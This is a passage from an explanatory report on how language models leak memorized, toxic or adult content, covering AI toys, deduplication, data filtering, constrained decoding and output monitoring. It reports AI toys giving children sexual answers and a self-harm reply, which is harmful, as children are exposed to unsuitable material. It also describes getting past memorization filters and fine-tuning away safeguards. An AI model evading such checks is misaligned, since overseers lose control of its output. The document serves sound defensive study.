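Kumma's information about kitchen drawers and sexual practices almost certainly came from pretraining. Common Sense Media gives a similar explanation for the toys it tested, arguing that models learn from adult internet content and that companies add safety layers afterwards. This plausibly accounts for how Bondu could explain "four twenty". But neither organization tested the explanation, and it doesn't address why the toys included such material in their answers.

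The way Kumma answered suggests that later training also played a part. It introduced kink with "some key points" and a numbered list that covered communication, trust and consent. This resembles a chatbot's answer to an adult who asks for information more than a passage from a pornographic site. GPT-4o probably learned the style when OpenAI trained it as an assistant. Kumma's habit of ending with a question could come from the same training or from FoloToy's instructions, since the toy is meant to keep a conversation going. The answer would be acceptable in ChatGPT, but it was a failure in Kumma because the toy is for children.

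That points to the product's design as the main cause, and Kumma's later improvement is consistent with this. FoloToy could hardly have changed what OpenAI's model learned in pretraining. But it may have rewritten the instruction, added a filter or switched to another model, so the improvement doesn't show which change worked. Model makers share some responsibility. A later PIRG report, described in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, found that leading AI companies do little to check how developers use their models, even models meant only for adults.

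Other strange remarks may not come from web text. One AI soft toy said "I can't help with killing you" without any prompting (Gach, 2026, *AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted*). The sentence resembles a safety refusal, which models learn after pretraining. The toy may have misheard a background noise as a violent request and refused it, much as Miko 3 misheard its own name. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a question about sex produced another reply intended for someone in crisis. A filter that treats all sensitive subjects alike could cause this. Both explanations are guesses, and checking them would require the recordings, the transcripts and the filter's log.

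Outsiders can run only a few of the tests. They can repeat a conversation many times and count the failures. If they know which model a toy uses, they can send that model the same questions, first with no instruction and then with a simple child-safety instruction of their own. If that instruction prevents the explicit answers, the toy company could have done better with the same model. Kumma's owners can also switch between models and ask each one the same questions, with the rest of the toy unchanged.

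Outsiders can't search GPT-4o's training data or compare the model with its base model, which OpenAI has not released. They usually can't read a toy's system prompt or see whether its filter failed, and often they don't know which model it uses. Murray and colleagues found OpenAI and Perplexity named only in the fine print of Curio's privacy terms, and couldn't establish which model Miko 3 used. In the BBC's case, nobody could find out who made the toy. A manufacturer that kept full records could quickly answer most of these questions, but only the company that trained the model can answer those about pretraining.

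## Does filtering the pretraining data prevent leaks?

A company that pretrains a model can remove unwanted text before the model learns from it. Web collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, so nearly all of this filtering has to be automated. The right filter depends on what the company wants to keep out.

### Removing repeated text

The main data remedy for memorized text is deduplication, which keeps one copy of each repeated passage and deletes the rest. Its advantage is that nobody needs to decide which passages are harmful. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

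The team wrote two programs. One finds exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. It joins the whole collection into a single string and alphabetically sorts all its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from any position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that start with the same passage end up next to each other, so the program can find every repeat in one pass down the list.

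The other program looks for whole documents that are nearly the same, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences and estimates the overlap J, the number of sequences that two documents share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both. Comparing every pair would take far too long. The program instead uses a shortcut that picks out a pair for closer inspection with probability

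1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This comes to 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5. The two exponents set how strict the filter is.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents lowered this to 0.19%, and removing exact repeats instead lowered it to 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original.

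*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) helps to explain why the effect is so large. In its experiments, models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that occurred once. If the same pattern holds at other counts, doubling the number of copies makes a passage eight times as likely to appear. One plausible reason is that small gains in token probability multiply over a passage. For example, raising the average token probability from 0.90 to 0.95 makes a 50-token passage about 15 times as likely.

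Kandpal and colleagues also found that a model trained on deduplicated data output about a twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original data. However, they tested two models trained by Lee and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues used the same family of models to confirm that deduplication reduces memorization. The three papers agree, but this part of their evidence comes from one set of fairly small models.

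### What deduplication misses

A filter that looks for 50 identical tokens can miss copies with small changes. Four evenly spaced changes in a 100-token passage are enough to escape it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token passages into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the result. They measured how well the model's probabilities distinguished these passages from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten identical copies, 0.87 when each copy differed from the original by four tokens, and 0.59 for a single copy.

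Such near copies are common. In The Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages also had a version that differed by no more than four tokens. But the experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and it measured whether the model showed signs of having been trained on a passage. Finding such signs is easier than getting the model to reproduce the passage.

Code raises a further problem because two programs can do the same thing in different words. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examined Python functions written by OLMo 3. When the model's output did the same thing as a training function, that function had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning (compared with 14 for the baseline group) but fewer than one in wording. The paper concludes that developers probably need to remove duplicates in meaning too. This may matter for copyright but matters less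 for leaks, because a coding assistant is mostly doing its job when it uses a common method it learned from 83 examples.

A more serious gap is that deduplication can miss short repeated text. "Thanks for watching" is only a few tokens, so a 50-token filter would leave it in many video captions. A phone number that appears on six different web pages would also survive unless the text around it matched. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication can't deal with bank passwords or medical records, which shouldn't be in the data even once.

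In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested two other ways to reduce memorization. They trained pairs of models, with up to eight billion weights, on the same web text and added extra passages to the data for one model in each pair. They randomly chose how many times each passage appeared, from once to 256 times, so differences in recall couldn't be due to the repeated passages being easier to memorize. Models memorized a passage less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set. Smaller models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.

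Wei and colleagues therefore recommend larger collections, with sensitive data placed early in training. A larger collection should help dilute a private detail that appears on only one page. It helps less with a software licence, because collecting more of the web also brings in more copies of the licence. Developers can place sensitive data early only if they know which data are sensitive, and in that case they can usually delete the data instead.

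### Word lists, classifiers and thresholds

Deduplication leaves an insult in the data if it appears only once. To remove it, a developer has to filter by content. The fastest way is a word list, which rejects documents that contain certain terms. A classifier is slower but can take context into account. It learns from labelled examples to score each document, and the developer discards those above a chosen threshold.

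Choosing a threshold is difficult because most documents are harmless. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will remove 9,500 abusive documents and 49,500 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it might catch 70% and wrongly flag 0.5%. It would then remove only 4,950 harmless documents, but 3,000 abusive ones would stay in the data.

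Filtering leaves a good deal behind in real collections. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for filtered collections from the FineWeb family, which consists of cleaned web pages. They searched one version, which a Swiss project had filtered to train its own language model, for terms from a dictionary of slurs and other abusive language. The 53 German terms averaged about 7,600 exact phrase matches each, as did the 75 French terms. The true averages may be higher, because the search software stops counting at 10,000 by default.

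These counts don't show how much of the remaining text is harmful. The top results for a rude German way of saying "shut up" included a joke encyclopedia and a page selling a mug. In a collection selected for educational value, a search for "vaccines cause autism" found sites that promote the claim and others that debunk it. To estimate the share of harmful documents, somebody would need to read random samples of both the documents that matched and those that didn't.

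### Whose text the filters remove

One of the searches also shows how a word list can remove the wrong pages. "Transtrender" is an insulting term for people accused of pretending to be transgender. The top results included two articles by supporters of transgender people explaining why nobody should use the word, and the website of an investment company called Transtrend. A filter that rejected every match would delete all three.

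*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies on cultural bias in filtering. One of them, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021), examined C4, a dataset filtered with a list of prohibited words. The filter disproportionately removed text about gay and lesbian people and text in African American English, much of it harmless.

This could cause leaks as well as unfairness. The translation model described earlier sometimes replaced neutral terms for sexual orientation with slurs. A model that has seen few neutral uses of such terms might make that mistake more often, though nobody has tested this.

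A classifier can do better than a list because it can distinguish an insult from an article about one. But it can also repeat the bias if the people who labelled its training examples marked a dialect or the name of a group as offensive. The 2025 study by Stranisci and Hardmeier suggests that the concern still applies. It is unknown whether the filters behind current commercial models share the bias. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data, but that none explains precisely what it removed, how, or how well this worked. A developer could check its own filter by running it on harmless passages with matching content that differ in dialect or in the group they discuss, then comparing how many it rejects for each dialect or group.

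### Removing a field of knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce models that knew little about topics related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Web documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed immediately, and a small classifier could then examine the rest. The process took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

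Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms, without using a classifier. In the last stage of training, which uses more scientific text, it removed 9.36% of documents. The version with a classifier removed 4.96%, so it kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed.

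The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed topics when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores in other subjects showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

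Fine-tuning on ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own harmless documents therefore has little reason to worry that the missing knowledge will return. The same kind of fine-tuning can bring back text that a model has only learned to suppress.

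Filtering doesn't protect against leaks when the information is in the prompt. A toy built on a filtered model could repeat adult material that it found through a web search or that an older sibling typed in. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the forbidden topic blocked most of these answers, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

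### Removing words instead of documents

An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep the article with that sentence in it or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026) avoid this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering individual tokens.

The researchers tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They labeled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool used to find features in Whisper's encoder. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to mark medical tokens throughout the training data. In one version, the model could still read the marked tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder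 replaced them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, it would need about one 7,000th of the computation used with token filtering with placeholders, and about one 30th of that used with document filtering. The gap grew with model size for both methods.

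The figure of 7,000 may be imprecise, because it seems to require extending the curve well below the smallest model. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. The largest model would then have used about 870 times as much computation as the smallest.

Other tests support the main finding. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, but they lost only a little accuracy in biology and none in unrelated subjects. Their free-form answers were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Removing medical knowledge doesn't stop a model from answering medical questions, so a toy whose model was trained without medical text may still answer them wrongly.

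The models could learn to refuse such questions, however. After training on examples of refusals, the model with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. This is encouraging for children's products because it suggests that a model can refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford think it learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model with placeholders was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a toy built this way might struggle to answer a simple question about where babies come from while refusing more explicit ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

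When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns somewhat less about everything else. It is also unclear whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

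### Can toxic data make a model easier to control?

Filtering out abuse may have a drawback that filtering out medicine doesn't. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion weights on a constant amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, whose share of the data they raised from 0% to 25%.

They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection that includes hateful statements about 13 groups:

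| Training data | No intervention | Prompt | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.40 | 32.12 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 29.07 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering and less toxic with it. The strong steering that produced the 2.63 also damaged the model's general ability to predict text, and it damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. But weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model, with much less damage. Above 10%, adding more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again.

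The benefit of adding 4chan data depended on the training that followed. After direct preference optimization, the technique that stopped GPT-2 swearing, the clean model scored 38.86 and the one with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45. After ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, they scored 39.27 and 37.62, a difference that would hardly justify adding abusive text to the data.

Li and colleagues propose that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is the largest value of

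|vᵢ · vⱼ|

over all other concepts j. When toxicity is badly entangled, steering away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. When it has a direction largely to itself, a developer can suppress it with less damage.

In a tiny model that had to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions, the entanglement of rare sequences fell as they became more common in the training data. The evidence for the billion-weight models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the internal activations slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan text than in one trained without it. This fits the explanation but doesn't measure the overlap between concepts.

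Besides being more toxic than C4, the 4chan text added slang, arguments and billions of extra tokens. Adding the same amount of harmless forum chat to another model's pretraining data would show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

It is also unclear how the result applies to large models. The best mixture contained roughly two billion tokens of 4chan. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so if only 0.1% of them were toxic, its training data would still have contained about seven times as much toxic text. Large models may therefore already get enough toxic text after normal filtering if the absolute number of examples matters, but they may not if the proportion matters. The experiment can't show which matters, because the number and the proportion rose together.

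### Do knowledge and tendencies really differ?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work out those facts. But a model that knows ordinary words and has seen people argue can put together an insult. In support, they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

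The distinction is sensible, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues' figures show that leaving out 4chan made the untreated model less toxic. Leaving it out was a disadvantage only after the researchers prompted the model to be respectful, steered it or trained it further. For a translation or transcription system that gets no such treatment, cleaner data may be better. Removing translation pairs with insults on only one side cut flagged translations by 89%, so filtering can weaken a tendency, at least when the tendency comes from a recognizable kind of example.

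The test prompts may also explain part of the difference. Many ToxiGen prompts are already hateful, so the test resembles the one in which O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt and filtering failed even for knowledge. A fairer test of leaks would use ordinary requests and count unprompted abuse.

The filters also differed in how much of their target they left behind. Medical filtering removed most of it, whereas C4 still contained abuse, and the model trained on C4 alone scored 41.40. Researchers could settle the matter by filtering medical text from one set of models' pretraining data and the same share of toxic text from another's, then testing both sets before and after the same further training. Until somebody does this, the claim that tendencies resist filtering is a reasonable hypothesis with limited support.

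### Who can use this remedy

Most companies that deploy a model can't filter its pretraining data, because another company trained the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which calls such models "prohibitively expensive for most actors" to develop independently.

Small models are a partial exception, because a medium-sized company could train its own and control all the data. Li and colleagues trained each of theirs in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. A model of that size would make a poor general chatbot but might be enough for a recognizer or translator with one narrow job.

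Other companies depend on what model makers offer. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and keep a complete one for trusted customers, made by adding the missing knowledge to the filtered model instead of training from scratch. The same approach could produce a model for children's products. Buyers can already ask what a supplier filtered and how it checked the result, and can choose a model with public training data if the answers are too vague. They can also deduplicate and filter their own fine-tuning data. If the base model still contains unwanted material, they have to control the model's outputs.

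## Can restricting the decoder prevent leaks?

A company can also restrict which tokens the decoder is allowed to pick, which is called constrained decoding. This can rule out an unwanted token completely, whereas an instruction can only make it less likely. Companies that rent a model can often use constrained decoding too, since OpenAI and Google offer versions of it.

### How a constraint works

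The developer first defines what counts as legal output, using a list, a pattern or a grammar (the formal rules of a format such as JSON). Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe what happens next. Before each token, a checking program tests every token in the vocabulary to see whether adding it to the text so far would keep the output legal. It sets the probability of all the others to zero. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the program rescales them:

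new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The program then picks a token and repeats the process. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same.

Suppose a company uses a model to label reviews as positive or negative, and somebody submits a train timetable. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.05, "negative" 0.03 and unrelated text 0.92. If only the two labels are allowed, their total probability, Z, is 0.08, and dividing by Z raises their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. This keeps the unrelated text out of the output, but it also hides the fact that the model had no good answer. A mixed review for which the model gave 0.60 to "positive", 0.36 to "negative" and 0.04 to everything else would produce the same two probabilities.

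Allowing a third label, "unclear", can help. If 0.12 of the 0.92 belonged to that label, Z would be 0.20, and "unclear" would get 0.60, while the other two labels would get 0.25 and 0.15. The program would then usually answer "unclear". This works only if the model already gives the label enough probability. If "unclear" had only 0.01 before rescaling, "positive" would still be the most likely answer, at 0.56, so the developer should explain the label in the prompt and test it on irrelevant inputs.

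The developer can also record Z before rescaling and send cases with a low Z to a person. A low Z is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the model had no good answer. In an experiment in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asked whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The prompt didn't mention the substitutes, so they must usually have had a low probability. The best of four small models still got the sentiment right 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% without a constraint.

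Checking one token at a time can also distort the choice between legal answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the checker doesn't consider how likely the rest of the answer is. Suppose the only legal answers are "very good" and "bad". The model gives "very" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.3, but after "very" it gives "good" only 0.1, because "disappointing" is much more likely. The model therefore rates "bad" five times as likely as "very good" (0.3 against 0.06). But the constrained program picks "very" two-thirds of the time, and then must write "good". If the list of answers is short, a developer can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the complete answers.

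### What each kind of constraint rules out

How much a constraint protects against leaks depends on how much freedom it leaves. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

| Constraint | Leaks it makes impossible | Leaks that can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set of answers | Everything outside the set, including copied passages, insults and adult facts | None if the set is clean, though the model can still pick the wrong answer |
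| Pattern, such as a date or nine digits | Anything with the wrong shape | Memorized text with the right shape, such as a real phone number |
| Data format with free-text fields | Text outside the fields | Every kind, inside the fields |
| Free text with banned phrases | The exact phrases on the list | Everything else, including the same idea in other words |

Maninger and colleagues tested patterns on code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They generated each pattern automatically from the service's published specification. Illegal web addresses, request types and arguments fell to zero. On their main test set, the share of correct requests roughly tripled when the model had to write the whole request. Many requests were still wrong because a legal request isn't always the one the user wanted.

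A pattern can allow more than it seems to. For one puzzle, Nguyen and colleagues limited answers to exactly four letters, which rules out a copied news article but still allows a four-letter obscenity.

Requiring a data format offers much less protection. A medical note with fields for "medication" and "remarks" can't begin with a greeting, but the remarks field could hold a page copied from Harry Potter. The developer can tighten the format by limiting "medication" to a list of real drugs and "remarks" to 100 characters. This would prevent long copies, but the remarks could still contain a short insult.

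Transcription and translation can't use the strongest constraints, because people can say almost anything. They are mostly limited to banned phrases.

### Google's closed set of replies

Smart Reply, which Google launched in November 2015, offered users of its Inbox app three short answers to an email. Its model learned from email rather than the web, but according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. The phrase was very common in the training data, so, like Whisper's "thank you", it was a safe guess when the model's confidence was low.

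Google fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply was in general, roughly as follows:

score = Pr(reply | email) / Pr(reply)

Suppose "I love you" has a probability of 2% both in general and after a particular email. Its score is 1. If "Tuesday works" has a probability of 0.01% in general and 1% after that email, its score is 100, so it ranks higher.

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* that banning words would have caught swearing and misspellings, but not a rude or overfamiliar reply such as "Leave me alone", in which every word is harmless. They instead limited the system to a closed set of replies. To build it, they grouped a few million of the most frequent sentences in the data by meaning and had people check the groups. Only sentences that many users had written could enter the set, and the software had already replaced names, phone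 numbers and email addresses with placeholders, so a reply could not reveal a stranger's phone number.

Scoring every reply in such a large set would have been too slow, so Kannan and colleagues stored the replies as a tree, in which replies that begin with the same words share a branch. The program extended the most probable partial replies word by word and dropped any that no longer matched the start of a reply in the set. It found the same best reply as a full search 93% of the time when it kept 16 partial replies at a time, and 99% of the time when it kept 128.

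Smart Reply could also make no suggestions. A smaller network first estimated whether the user was likely to send a short reply, a step meant to exclude newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. The system made suggestions for only about 11% of messages. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept this step.

By 2016, Smart Reply was helping write 10% of the replies that Inbox users sent from phones. But a closed set can't cover everything people write. In a sample of ten million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once. A closed set also doesn't prevent a reply from appearing in the wrong place. "I love you" was one of the example groups Google used to build the set, so the adjusted score, not the closed set, kept the phrase out of business emails.

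### Banning offensive words during translation

In 2023, researchers published two methods for removing added toxicity during translation without retraining the system. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues introduced one of them, MinTox, in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. MinTox first translates normally and checks the result against a list of offensive words. If the translation contains a listed word and the source doesn't, MinTox bans that word and translates the sentence again.

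ReSeTOX, by García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), shifts the probabilities instead of setting any to zero. When it detects toxicity in a partial translation, it slightly changes the stored values that determine how the model uses the preceding words. The change balances making toxic continuations less likely against keeping the other probabilities close to their original values. ReSeTOX then rescores the candidate translations.

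García Gilabert and colleagues report that ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by 57% on average across 164 languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared both methods on a small No Language Left Behind model and counted translations with a listed word:

| System | Flagged, Wikimedia sentences | Flagged, template sentences | BLEU, Wikimedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.592% | 0.407% | 17.96 |
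| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 0.232% | 16.59 |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 0.030% | 17.29 |

MinTox reduced the share of flagged translations by over 90% on both sets, with a small loss of translation quality. The result on the template sentences is more meaningful, because many flags on the Wikimedia sentences may be false alarms. García Gilabert and colleagues examined the Wikimedia translations flagged in six languages and found that none of the nine was offensive. Avoiding a harmless word on the list lowers the count but doesn't make the translation less offensive.

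MinTox worked less well when the system produced speech, reducing flagged translations by a quarter to a half. It controls only the text that the system writes first, which later components turn into sound. The researchers also had to transcribe the speech with Whisper before checking it, which could add errors.

The word list that MinTox uses to find offensive words was also used to measure its success, so Costa-jussà and colleagues checked some results by hand. Of the Spanish translations from speech that the list had flagged before MinTox was applied, 826 were really offensive. Afterward, the list still flagged 59 offensive translations and missed another 17, mostly because the system had switched to "burro", an insult that wasn't on the list. The true reduction was therefore about 91%, slightly less than the 93% calculated from the list alone.

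A banned word can even reappear unchanged, because the same word can be split into tokens in different ways and MinTox banned only one of them. It banned the Catalan word "porqueria" (filth) as the sequence "por", "quer", "ia", but the word survived because the model could also build it from "por", "qu" and "eria". A safer program would check the letters that the tokens spell.

Removing an insult can still leave the translation wrong. MinTox changed "stupid" to the correct word for "plump" in one case, but in another it replaced an obscene translation of "hearing-impaired girl" with nonsense containing the word "herring". García Gilabert and colleagues found that ReSeTOX tended to work better on invented insults than on mistranslated ones, though this pattern was weak in languages with plentiful data. For mistranslations, they recommend filtering the training data instead.

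### Blocking text copied from the training data

The obvious way to keep a model from leaking memorized text is to forbid it from repeating its training data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a constraint, called MemFree, to test how much it would help. Before accepting a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs in the training data. If so, the decoder has to pick another token.

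The check has to be fast, and the training data may run to hundreds of gigabytes. MemFree therefore stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. Storing every ten-token sequence in The Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out rarer sequences, so it can't protect a private detail that appears on a single web page.

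MemFree prevents exact copies of the sequences it stores, but near copies get through. Suppose the prompt ends in the middle of a memorized passage. The next token would complete a forbidden ten-token sequence, so the model has to choose a different token. Every ten-token sequence that includes the changed token is new, so the model can copy the next nine tokens exactly. It then has to change the eleventh token and every tenth token after that. A 50-token passage can get past the filter with only five changes.

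Those changes can be tiny. Ippolito and colleagues saw models misspell a word, change a capital letter, add a space or write "&" for "and", then continue the memorized passage. MemFree made the output less similar to the training text, particularly for passages that occurred many times. But on a sample with many such passages, the average similarity to the true continuation stayed at about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for the largest model.

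A commercial filter had the same weakness. GitHub Copilot offered an option to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game Quake III until the researchers gave the variables French names. It then wrote the function with French names throughout. The filter also failed without this deliberate change. When the researchers gave Copilot only the start of widely copied files, its completions passed the filter because they contained small errors or different spacing.

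Ippolito and colleagues conclude that blocking exact copies is necessary but not sufficient to prevent leaks. A limit below ten tokens would catch more near copies but also block ordinary phrases.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

A constraint that prevents leaks may still be a bad choice if it makes the product less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that requiring formats such as JSON often reduced accuracy on reasoning problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% on school mathematics when it answered in ordinary text, but 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. On classification tasks, however, JSON output did about as well as ordinary text and sometimes better.

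Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On one puzzle, every JSON answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. A developer can fix this flaw in the output design by putting the reasoning first.

Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it separately. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Most newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose score on one mathematics test fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, but by only about three when the model was just asked for XML.

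How much accuracy a model loses also depends on how difficult the task is for it. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve hard mathematics problems while filling in a detailed JSON form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and its loss persisted even with four times as many tokens. When the models solved the problem in ordinary text first and then filled in the form, Haiku and GPT-4o mini recovered at least four-fifths of their lost accuracy.

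In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that enforcing a format does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Their proof follows from the rescaling step. The probability of a legal answer after constraining is

Pr(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can't lower the probability of the correct answer, as long as that answer is legal. In their experiments on open models, constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gain from ruling out invalid answers, beyond enforcing the format, was 17.4 percentage points.

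This seems to contradict the 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured with identical prompts. One likely reason is that the two studies scored answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to find the answer even when the format was wrong, while Nguyen and colleagues counted any badly formatted answer as a failure, even valid JSON inside code-block markers. Under that rule, Gemma 2's score on school mathematics rose from 0% to 86.7% with constrained decoding, mainly because almost none of its unconstrained answers had passed the format check. That improvement matters to software that needs exact JSON, but it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics. The proof also assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't cover constraints that change it.

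A more important limit for leaks is that the proof guarantees only that correct answers don't become less likely, and wrong legal answers can also become more likely. In the earlier example, if "bad" is the correct answer, constraining raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.33, but it also raises the probability of "very good" from 0.06 to 0.67. For the train timetable, neither "positive" nor "negative" is correct, so the guarantee doesn't apply unless "unclear" is also legal.

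For most products with short answers, a sensible design is to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the final answer. The software must then hide the reasoning from users, because that unconstrained text could contain any kind of leak.

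## Can monitoring catch leaks before users see them?

A transcript, a translation or a toy's reply usually has to be free text, so leaks can still occur when the decoder is restricted. A company can also check the model's output and block, replace or flag anything that fails the check. This requires no access to the model's weights or training data, so companies that rent a model can do it too.

### What each kind of check detects

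| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Known phrases, such as the sign-offs that Whisper invents | The same idea in new words |
| Toxicity classifier | Abusive or sexual language, including new wording | Irrelevant but polite text, and most private details |
| Second language model acting as judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Cases that the instructions leave out or the judge misreads |
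| Match against known texts | Long copies of texts in its index | Short copies, and texts that aren't in the index |
| Topic check | Material outside the product's subject | Leaks that stay on the subject |
| Comparison with the input | Output that the input doesn't support | Faults in open conversation, where no input determines the answer |

Ready-made filters rely heavily on classifiers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how the system for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service, rates both the user's request and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at four levels of severity. Customers can also ban specific terms or patterns. The classifiers might catch an obscene threat in a transcript, but "thanks for watching" fits none of their categories. Microsoft doesn't apply this system to audio models such as Whisper, so a company would have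 to send the finished transcript to a separate check.

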